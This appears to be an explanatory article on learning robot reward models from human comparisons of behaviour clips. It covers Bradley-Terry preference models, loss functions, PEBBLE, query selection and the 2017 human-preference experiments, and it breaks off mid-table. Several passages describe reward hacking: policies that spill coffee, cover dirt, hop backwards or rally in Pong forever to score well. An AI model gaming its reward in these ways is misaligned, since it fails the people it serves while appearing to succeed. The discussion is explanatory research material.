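# Preference reward models for robots: learning what people want from comparisons of behaviour

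## What is a preference reward model, and why give one to a robot?

A preference reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to what a robot does in each situation. A computer fits the function to people's answers to the question "which of these two behaviours is better?", and the robot then learns to act in ways that score highly. The method suits jobs, including much housework, where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it.

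### The terms, with a cup of coffee

A robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table where people are sitting. Ten times a second, its computer reads the sensors and chooses a movement. The *state* is the situation at that instant: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and tilt of the cup, how full the cup is, and where people's hands are. The *action* is the motor command, and a state and its action together form a *state-action pair*. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run from counter to table. At ten steps a second, a six-second run has 60 steps.

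Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error when every step earns a number, the *reward*. The aim is a high total over the whole run, and that total is the *return*. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition, which in slightly different letters is

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h)$$

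Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H$ its number of steps, and $r(s_h, a_h)$ the reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward five seconds (50 steps) into the carry counts for about 61% of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.5%, so the robot has almost no reason to work towards it.

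The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. When a robot delivering coffee holds the cup level just above the table, the state has a high value even though the reward for delivery hasn't arrived yet. The value is low if the cup is slipping out of the gripper, even before any coffee spills.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

Somebody has to supply the reward. The people at the table want their coffee soon, and they want it in the cup. They want the arm to stay clear of their faces and elbows, and they would probably rather it didn't lurch, even when nothing spills. A programmer might turn this into a reward for each step:

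$$r = 100\,[\text{cup on table}] - 1 - 5\,[\text{tilt above } 15^\circ] - 20\,[\text{person within 30 cm}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the run ends when the cup reaches the table. The standalone −1 is meant to encourage speed, and the tilt term is meant to prevent spills.

If we ignore discounting, a careful policy that keeps its distance from people, takes 60 steps and spills nothing earns 100 − 60 = 40. A violent policy that also keeps its distance takes 20 steps with the cup perfectly upright, but starts and stops so hard that a third of the coffee slops over the rim. It earns 100 − 20 = 80. Trial and error will favour the violent policy, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. The programmer penalised tilt because tilt is easy to measure and usually goes with spilling, but a full cup also spills when it accelerates.

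The obvious fix is to penalise spilled coffee, which requires a sensor to detect spills and a weight for the penalty. Sensors can miss things. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The weight is also hard to choose. Suppose a spill loses 1,000 points and even the careful policy spills one time in five. Its expected return is then 40 − 200 = −160. If runs stop after 100 steps, an arm that never lifts the cup loses only 100 points, so standing still scores higher. The survey lists unknown trade-offs of this kind among the main difficulties of reward design, along with events so bad that the correct penalty would be infinite, which standard algorithms cannot handle.

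Experts make the same mistakes. Driving, like carrying coffee, involves many concerns (progress, collisions, the law, fuel, the comfort of passengers) that a designer must combine into one number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 rewarded rules of thumb for good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves erratically. The tilt term in the coffee formula is the same kind of rule of thumb. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a formula that works in every situation its designer thought of may still fail in a new one. The coffee formula, for example, may fail when the arm has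 to carry a wine glass.

More recently, researchers have used large language models to write reward code and revise it based on how the trained policy behaves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods in simulation. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward, but the two human raters, both co-authors of the study, found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards could earn a comparable score. Another policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

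Hand-written rewards do work for some jobs. The same raters' judgements of whether the robot had finished the task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, such as pressing a button, but at 0.36 on the patient-care tasks. The suggested explanation is that success in care depends on things like contact force, which are hard to see in a video. If so, this is also a problem for preference learning, because a person comparing two clips of the scratching arm may miss the 3 kilonewtons of force too.

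### Four kinds of human input

The most direct alternative to a formula is a *demonstration*. The person guides the arm through a good carry, and the computer records 60 sensible state-action pairs at once. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for a reward that would explain them. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks: many different rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, the robot has trouble outperforming its teacher, and people often don't demonstrate what they want a machine to do. The person must also be able to do the task with the robot's body, which is hard when the arm has seven joints and the cup is full.

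A *numerical rating* needs no such skill. The person watches one carry and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In principle, ratings provide more information than a ranking because they also show how much better one run is than another. But the person has to keep the scale steady, and a run that gets a 7 in the morning, when most runs are bad, may get a 5 in the afternoon, when the arm has improved. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

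With a *correction*, the person improves the robot's behaviour by pushing the arm away from someone's elbow during the run or by editing the path afterwards. This shows where the run went wrong and what would have been better there. It requires close attention and enough skill to produce the better version. If the person edits the path afterwards, the computer has both versions and can treat them as a pair in which the person prefers the edited one.

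A *comparison* requires the least from the annotator, who watches two clips, each a stretch of a trajectory, and picks one. Someone whose own hands shake can still see which carry is steadier. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, and less prone to bias and inconsistency. However, a plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which of the 60 steps made the difference. The fitted reward can therefore reflect a coincidence in the data. If all the smooth carries happened to involve a blue mug, a reward for blue mugs would fit the answers as well as a reward for smoothness. Comparisons are also hard to interpret when the clips begin in different states, because the annotator may simply have preferred one starting position. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such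 preferences.

These inputs combine well, and a common recipe starts from a few demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons.

### The loop

In principle a person could sit beside the arm and reward every step. If training took 10,000 carries of 60 steps, that would be 600,000 judgements, each of them due immediately. Preference-based learning asks the person now and then, and lets a fitted function do the scoring in between:

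1. The robot carries the cup under its current policy, badly at first. Software cuts the recordings into clips and pairs them up.
2. An annotator picks the better clip of each pair. Many systems also accept "equally good".
3. The computer adjusts the reward model so that the clips the annotator preferred tend to score higher than the ones they beat.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward.
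5. The new policy produces new recordings, and the process starts again.

Repeating the steps matters because the first clips all show spilled coffee, so the answers can only establish that less spilling is better. Once the arm can keep the coffee in the cup, pairs start to differ in smoothness or in distance from people. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out a mismatch that more rounds don't remove. Step 3 fits the reward model to predict answers, but step 4 uses it to train a policy, and a model that predicts answers well may still produce a mediocre policy. Some researchers instead make a single pass over a fixed set of recordings, usually because new trials would be slow or dangerous.

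### The reward model and the preference model

Step 3 contains an assumption about people. The reward model gives numbers to state-action pairs, but annotators never report such numbers. They report "the left one". To connect the two, researchers assume a rule that turns the qualities of two clips into the probability that an annotator prefers the first. That rule is the *preference model*. The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, here with the quality of a clip taken as the sum of the rewards within it:

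$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(G(B) - G(A)\big)}$$

If the rewards in clip A add up to 5 and those in clip B add up to 3, the rule predicts that the annotator will choose A about 88% of the time. If the sums are equal, it predicts that the annotator will choose each clip half the time.

The same answers can lead to different rewards under different rules. Say clip A shows a lovely smooth carry with a splash at the very end, clip B is slow and a bit clumsy throughout, and the annotator picks B. Under the summing rule, the computer should make the splash cost more than the smoothness earned. But suppose the annotator only remembers how clips end. Then the choice carries no information about smoothness at all, and the summing rule has drawn a lesson from nothing. So a robot can go wrong because its reward model is too crude, for instance because it has no access to what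 happened a second ago, or because the preference model misdescribes the annotator. More answers won't by themselves fix either problem. (Wirth and colleagues use "preference model" in another sense, for a learned predictor of which action an expert would prefer in a given state.)

### Origins

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two independent papers from 2011, one by Cheng and colleagues and the other *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011). Akrour and colleagues were motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal is a collective behaviour and nobody knows what each robot should do, let alone how to demonstrate it. Their robot showed a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a program fitted an estimate of the return to the rankings and used it to find the next policy to show. They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting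 robots. The estimate was already something like a reward model, because it described each run by the share of time spent in various clusters of sensor and motor readings and gave each cluster a weight. A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a method for choosing which policy to show next, and on two simulated problems it matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips from the same starting state, often only ten steps long. It learned a policy directly, without a reward model. On one task, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Both 2012 studies used a program in place of the expert, so their numbers don't account for human fatigue or changes of mind.

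In 2017, Wirth and colleagues sorted the existing methods by what they learn from preferences: a policy, a predictor of further preferences, or a numerical function that scores behaviour. Reward models belong to the third group, which became dominant after Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short clips that same year. Developers of language models then adopted the same approach, with people comparing or ranking written answers to a prompt, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use. Kaufmann and colleagues credit it with a decisive role in steering large language models towards what people want, and they use the name broadly to include ratings, corrections and other kinds of input. One score can be enough for a chatbot's whole answer, but a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee needs a score every tenth of a second, which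 annotators have not supplied.

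## How do comparisons of clips become a reward for each state and action?

People judge whole clips, so a computer has to work out the reward for each step. It starts with a guess for every step, adds up the guesses within each clip, and adjusts them until the totals predict which clips people pick. It compares only the totals with people's choices, so it never checks a single step's reward on its own.

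### From two totals to a probability

Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's current guess, where the hat marks an estimate. The partial return of clip A is the sum of the guesses over its steps:

$$R(A) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)$$

The Bradley-Terry model takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952 as a rule for paired contests. Each contestant has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two strengths together. Partial returns can be negative, so preference learning uses $\exp R$ as the strength:

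$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

The sign $\succ$ means that the annotator prefers the clip on its left. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp R(A)$ gives the form in the previous section, a logistic function of the difference between the totals. If A's total is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

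The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction when the clips are equally long. A step with a reward of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of its clip by about 1.65, wherever it occurs in the clip.

### Measuring the misfit

The computer also needs a number for how badly the predictions fit the answers. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator picks A, 0 if the annotator picks B, and 0.5 for a tie. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, give the usual loss, which for a single comparison is

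$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

The loss for each comparison is the cross-entropy between the annotator's answer and the model's prediction, and training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. If the model gives A a 62% chance, the loss is 0.47 if the annotator picks A and 0.97 if they pick B. If the model gives A a 99% chance and the annotator picks B, the loss is 4.6, so a confident mistake raises the average much more than an uncertain one.

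The loss for a tie is lowest when the two totals are equal. If ten people see the same pair and seven pick A, the average loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.7, which requires a difference of about 0.85 between the totals. Yes-or-no answers can therefore produce rewards of different sizes, because the model learns a small difference where answers are split and a large one where they agree. If all ten pick A, increasing the difference always lowers the loss, so programmers limit it by stopping training early or penalising large weights in the network.

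Anyone who implements this should check which clip each label refers to. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the label 1 as a preference for the second clip, but its printed loss multiplies that label by the log-probability that the first is preferred. Code that followed this formula would learn to reward the clips that people rejected. The error is presumably a misprint, since the paper's own models performed well.

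### One update by hand

Take two clips of the coffee-carrying arm, each only two steps long. In clip A the arm lurches and then holds the cup level over the table. In clip B it carries the cup smoothly and then swings it past someone's face. The reward model starts with guesses of 0.2 and 0.5 for the steps in A, and 0.4 and −0.2 for those in B. The totals are 0.7 and 0.2, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.5)} \approx 0.62$$

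The annotator picks A. Gradient descent then moves each reward a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to $R(A)$ is $P - y$, here 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. Since $R(A)$ is a plain sum, the slope is the same for each reward in A, with the opposite sign for each reward in B. With a step size of 1, every reward in A rises by 0.38 and every reward in B falls by 0.38. The difference between the totals grows from 0.5 to about 2.0, and the predicted probability rises to 0.88.

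The model now predicts this answer much better, but its rewards for the individual steps have become worse, and a robot trained on them would learn to lurch. The reward for the lurch has risen to 0.58 because the lurch was in the winning clip, and the reward for smooth carrying has dropped to 0.02 because it was in the losing one.

A second comparison can fix this if it shares steps with the first. Clip C begins with the smooth carry from clip B and ends with the level hold from clip A. The annotator compares A and C and picks C. The model had given C only a 36% chance of being picked, so the correction is larger, at 0.64. The level hold is in both clips, so its reward rises and falls by 0.64 and does not change overall. The reward for the lurch falls, and the reward for the smooth carry rises.

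| Step | Starting reward | After A beats B | After C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurch | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| Hold the cup level over the table | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Carry the cup smoothly | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Swing the cup past a face | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The rewards are now in a sensible order, but the second update also reduced the predicted probability for the first pair from 0.88 to 0.68. Real training uses much smaller steps and goes through the answers many times, so that the rewards settle at values that fit all the comparisons together.

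Even then, two comparisons cannot determine four rewards. Suppose we add 10 to the rewards for holding the cup level and for swinging it past a face. The additions cancel in both pairs, because the first pair has the level hold in one clip and the swing in the other, and the second has the level hold in both clips. The predictions don't change, but swinging the cup past a face now earns 9.42 and smooth carrying earns 0.66. Comparing a carry that is smooth throughout with one that includes a swing would expose the error.

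### From a table to a network

A real arm almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a table with one entry per state-action pair would be useless. A neural network instead computes the reward from the joint angles, the tilt of the cup, the distance to people and so on. The computer adjusts the network's weights $\psi$, which all the steps share:

$$\Delta\psi = \alpha\,(y - P)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\psi \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A) - \sum_t \nabla_\psi \hat r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\Big]$$

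Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and each gradient $\nabla_\psi \hat r$ is the direction of weight change that raises the reward for that step fastest. The rewards no longer move by exactly 0.38 each, and the update also changes the rewards of similar steps that no annotator has seen. Different comparisons can therefore affect the same rewards without sharing an identical step. For example, lurches resemble one another, so if they appear mostly in clips that lose, their reward goes down.

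Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, use a version simple enough to work through by hand. They first estimate a total reward for each trajectory from the comparisons and divide it evenly among the steps. A decision tree then sorts the steps into groups by simple rules, and each group's reward is the average of its steps' shares. Suppose one group contains all the lurching steps, 10 from a popular carry with a share of 0.5 each and 30 from an unpopular one with a share of −0.1 each. The reward for lurching is then (10 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.05. Without the second carry it would have been 0.5. On simulated aircraft-handling tasks, this crude averaging was broadly competitive with neural networks.

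### How wrong are the step rewards in practice?

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. They used the summing formula and the cross-entropy loss to fit a network to comparisons, but the network output an *advantage* (how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state) instead of a reward. The robot then learned by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. In one version, each action's weight was based on its own learned advantage, while in the other, every action in a clip got the same weight, based on the clip's total.

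With 500 comparisons, the robots that used clip totals succeeded 78% of the time, while those that used single-step numbers succeeded 67% or 63% of the time, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were 51–52% with clip totals and 40–44% with single-step numbers. Both versions used the same answers and networks, so relying on individual steps lowered the success rate by between 8 and 15 percentage points.

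The set-up favours clip totals, though. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when skill varies within a clip. A robot that weights whole clips gives a lurch the same weight as the level hold that follows it in the same clip. The experiment is good evidence that the per-step numbers were poor, but weaker evidence that robots can do without them.

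Longer clips made the problem worse. When the policy used single-step numbers, success dropped sharply once clips had more than one step, and most of the drop occurred by about 16 steps. Shorter clips had more comparisons, which may explain part of the drop, but success fell much less with weighting by clip totals, which used the same answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which compares entire trajectories, attributes noise in its results to the same difficulty of assigning credit to steps.

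Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons would remove the ambiguity and fix the reward of every possible step, provided that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that they compare clips of every length. Those comparisons include one that no actual annotator could make, between a single step and an empty clip, which has a total reward of zero. If people preferred the step 73% of the time, its reward would have to be 1.

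If people compare only complete runs, from start to finish, some ambiguity about the reward remains, but it is mostly harmless. For example, a robot delivering coffee might receive the whole reward when the cup reaches the table, or receive part of it each time the cup gets closer and lose that part if it retreats. If the partial rewards are assigned in the right way, which researchers call potential shaping, both versions predict the same answers to the comparisons and make the same policies optimal.

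The proof depends on annotators making mistakes. If they always picked the clip with the higher total, their answers would show only the order of the totals, not how far apart they are. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain, for example when the robot must weigh a probable drip against a small chance of dropping the cup. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives small decision problems in which comparisons of one-step or two-step clips, under the summing rule, can fail to identify the right policy.

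### The 2017 experiments

Before 2017, most systems scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward model and the policy, and trained them at the same time while people kept comparing clips. They report that people judged only about 0.1% of the learning system's interactions with its environment.

The clips lasted between one and two seconds. Robot clips were 1.5 seconds long, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Longer clips gave the model more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clip at which viewing time had begun to grow in proportion to length. Single-step clips would have avoided the problem of dividing credit among steps, but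 on the robot tasks they worked much worse for the same number of answers.

An annotator could pick either clip, call a tie, or say "can't tell". Ties counted half for each clip, as in the loss above, and "can't tell" answers did not count. The method fitted three reward networks, each to a different random resample of the answers, then put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. This *ensemble* made the reward less dependent on any one network. The method also used disagreement among the three to help choose which pairs to show people next.

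Christiano and colleagues also assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes

$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

Suppose A's total is 10 higher than B's, but the annotator picks B by mistake. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss of 10, so one mistake can outweigh dozens of sensible answers. With the allowance for mistakes, the probability is about 5% and the loss is 3.

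In the main tests, the learner could not see the task reward. The tests covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, including hopping, running, swimming and balancing a pole. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the human answers. Each answer took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots nearly matched ones trained on the task reward, although learning was less stable. In a separate test, a program answered by picking whichever clip had the higher task reward. Robots trained on 1,400 of these answers did slightly better on average than robots trained on the task reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before something good. Spreading credit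 unfairly raised the reward for the lurch, but it can help when the steps before a success really did lead to it.

On most of the robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. They were clearly better for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. For each game, people gave 5,500 answers, and the results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of program answers. With human answers, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of learner trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking and the score did not.

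Each human result comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of these differences. One author also supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor forces from the task rewards because annotators can't see forces in a video. That was fair to the annotators, but it left out invisible harm of the kind that matters when a robot scratches a patient's itch.

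The best-known result is a backflip. Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg, learned to flip, land upright and do it again. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the authors' time. The evidence is a video, because there was no task reward for backflips to measure the result against. A backflip suits the method because it is easy to recognise but hard to put in a formula. With another 800 comparisons, the authors taught a two-legged robot to run forward on one leg.

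Another test showed why it is important to ask questions throughout training. When the program standing in for people compared only clips from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

### What the formula assumes about people

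Most methods that learn a reward from preference pairs still use the Bradley-Terry formula, according to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The formula's standard form rests on four assumptions.

1. **Every step counts equally.** A splash in the last tenth of a second has the same weight as one at the beginning. Some later models give certain moments more weight. Christiano and colleagues also left out discounting within a clip, which amounts to assuming that annotators don't care when things happen.

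2. **People judge each step alone.** The reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markovian. If the state records how much coffee is in the cup but not how much there was at the start, a half-full cup earns the same whether someone poured half a cup or the arm spilled the rest.

3. **Answers are noisy in one fixed way.** Bewley and colleagues write the formula with a *temperature* $\beta$ that divides the difference between the totals. In the earlier example with totals of 5 and 3, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 lowers the better clip's chance from 88% to 62%. The standard method uses one temperature for everything. An annotator at the end of a long shift is supposed to be as reliable as at the start, and a pair that is hard to see is supposed to be no noisier than a clear one with the same difference in reward. The 10% allowance for random answers changes the shape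 of the noise but keeps it fixed.

4. **All annotators share one reward.** If 60% of people like a fast carry and 40% like a slow one, the loss is lowest when the fast carry's total is higher by 0.4. The model would reach the same figure if everyone slightly preferred speed and sometimes answered wrongly. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons why human answers did worse on the games.

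The 2017 results with human annotators are not a clean test of these assumptions, because the instructions told people how to judge. Contractors were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which discouraged them from considering where the robot might be heading. For a reaching task, the instructions also told them how to combine good and bad stretches, by treating being close to the target for a while and far away for a while as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

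A program that always picks the clip with the higher total task reward satisfies all four assumptions by design, with no noise in its choices. Success with such a program is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions fit people. Kim and colleagues compared the program's answers with their own on the same pairs and found frequent disagreement. In a maze task, for instance, the human judges considered which way the robot was heading, but the program did not.

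## How does a robot learn from the reward model, and how many comparisons does it need?

A robot learns from a reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's output as the reward. The number of comparisons needed depends on the task and on who answers. Studies of simulated walking have used between 50 and about 2,000 comparisons, and studies of simulated arms between 100 and 50,000, mostly with a program answering in place of a person. One person answered 1,000 comparisons to teach a drone to fly loops.

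### Learning online or from recordings

In *online* learning, the robot and the reward model improve together through the loop described in the first section. If the reward model mistakenly gives a high reward for tipping the cup, the policy will learn to tip it. The next clips will then show the robot tipping the cup, and the annotator can reject that behaviour.

*Offline* learning uses existing recordings. Annotators compare clips cut from them, the computer fits the reward model once and uses it to score every recorded step, and an algorithm fits a policy to the scored recordings. The arm spills no more coffee during training, but annotators never compare clips of the new policy, so they have no chance to reject the tipping.

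The new policy may also choose actions that are not in the recordings. The algorithm has to estimate their values, and because it favours actions with high estimates, it tends to pick ones whose values it has overestimated. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, for example by training it to imitate them with more weight on the better ones.

### When the reward keeps changing

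Online learning has a different problem because the reward changes every time the computer updates the reward model. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from the current policy's latest runs and then discard them, so the rewards they use are mostly up to date. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for this reason, but these algorithms need a great many runs. *Off-policy* algorithms need fewer because they store every step and its reward in a *replay buffer* and learn from it repeatedly. However, each stored reward comes from the reward model in use at the time, so it may be out of date.

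In the previous section's worked example, the reward for a lurch was 0.58 after one comparison and −0.06 after two. If half the lurches in the buffer are stored with the old reward and half with the new one, the algorithm learns an average reward of 0.26 and keeps encouraging lurches, which the current model penalises. The outdated reward also inflates the values of the steps that lead up to a lurch, because the algorithm estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

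### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made off-policy learning work in spite of this, and several later methods build on it. It has four steps:

1. **Explore without labels.** For the first 10,000 steps the robot earns a reward for novelty, based on how far its current state is from similar states in the buffer. An arm that has spent a while hovering over the counter earns more by reaching somewhere new. Without this step, the annotator's first clips would show random twitching, with little to choose between them.
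2. **Ask.** The annotator compares pairs of clips, and the computer fits three reward models to the answers with the usual summing formula and cross-entropy loss.
3. **Relabel.** The computer replaces the reward of every step in the buffer with the current reward model's score.
4. **Learn.** An off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic improves the policy using the relabelled buffer and new runs. Then the process returns to step 2.

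After relabelling, every lurch in the buffer has a reward of −0.06. The value estimates still reflect the old rewards until further training corrects them. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

In most of the 2021 tests, a program answered the comparisons by picking the clip with the higher task reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 of these answers matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the task reward. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own counterpart trained on the task reward, even with 2,100 answers. Arm tasks needed more, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for jobs like pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds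 per answer, a person would need between 42 and 69 hours to give 50,000 answers.

The researchers also compared behaviours themselves, for at most an hour per task. With 50 comparisons they taught the one-legged Hopper a backflip (the 2017 backflip took 900), and with 200 they taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, but with 200 human comparisons it learned to use both. These are video demonstrations by people who knew the method well, so they are weak evidence of how many comparisons a newcomer would need.

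### Which pairs are worth asking about?

At five seconds per answer, an annotator gets through 720 pairs in an hour, so it matters which pairs they see. Suppose three reward models, fitted to the same answers from different starting weights, predict these chances that the annotator will prefer the clip named first:

| Pair | Three predictions | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Entropy of the average prediction | Information gain |
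|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, smooth carry or fast, jerky carry | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.33 | 1.00 bit | 0.35 bits |
| Steady carry or dropped cup | 99%, 98%, 97% | 0.01 | 0.14 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Two almost identical carries | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |

*Ensemble disagreement*, the method from 2017, picks the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. *Information gain* measures how much an answer should reveal about which model is right. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, choose pairs this way. With $n$ models it is

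$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar P$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is the entropy, which runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit for a coin toss. The sum is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. For the choice between smooth and fast, the average prediction is 50%, so $H(\bar P)$ is 1 bit. The models' entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65, so the gain is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits.

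Asking about the dropped cup is pointless because all three models already predict the answer. Asking about the near-identical carries is also pointless, because the person is equally likely to pick either one whichever model is right. PEBBLE's default method chooses the comparisons with the most uncertain predictions, so it rates the near-identical carries as highly as the smooth and fast ones.

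*Volume removal*, a rule that Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017, can go wrong in the same way. The computer keeps a collection of candidate rewards, each weighted by how plausible it is. An answer reduces the weight of the candidates that predicted otherwise, and the rule picks the pair that will remove the most weight even if the person gives the less helpful answer. If the three models in the table are the candidates, a preference for the smooth carry leaves them with 90%, 50% and 10% of their weight. Either answer therefore removes half of the total. For the dropped cup, the likely answer removes only 2%. For the near-identical carries, either answer again removes half, but it takes the same share from every candidate, so the computer learns nothing. With Bradley-Terry answers, the rule therefore needs a safeguard against pairs that look alike. Liu and colleagues point out that the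 2017 method is also limited because it assumed known *dynamics*, meaning a formula for how each action changes the state.

Selecting comparisons carefully doesn't always help. In PEBBLE's tests, selecting by disagreement or by entropy beat random choice on four-legged walking but made no difference on two simpler tasks.

### Getting more from each answer

The robot records far more clips than anyone will compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's own predictions to label some of the rest. If the model gives one clip of an unlabelled pair a chance above 99% (99.9% on some tasks) of being preferred, the computer trains the model on that prediction as if it were an annotator's answer. Under the summing formula, 99% requires a gap of about 4.6 between the clips' totals, which rules out close calls but not confident mistakes. If the model has picked up a coincidence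 such as the blue mug, these *pseudo-labels* may repeat it, and training on them will entrench the error.

SURF also turns each real answer into several examples by cutting equally long, shorter stretches from the two clips and keeping the label. Someone who prefers a smooth carry will usually still prefer it if the clip starts a little later. But if the annotator rejected a clip for a splash at the very end, and the shorter version leaves out the splash, the label may be wrong. Park and colleagues report about 100% success on a simulated arm task with a few hundred scripted answers, where PEBBLE reached about 50%.

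Recorded steps also show what each action led to, and a robot can learn from this without asking a person for more comparisons. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called REED. It trains a network on every recorded step to turn each state-action pair into a list of numbers that predicts an encoded version of the next state. A simple layer on top of the network, fitted to the comparisons, turns the same numbers into a reward. Two different motor commands that both make the coffee slosh should get similar numbers, so an answer about one also changes the reward for the other.

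Metcalf and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that REED does as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods do with 500. Each score in the table below is an average over the whole of training, so faster learning raises it. A robot trained on the task reward would score 1.

| Simulated task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | PEBBLE with REED, 50 comparisons | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons |
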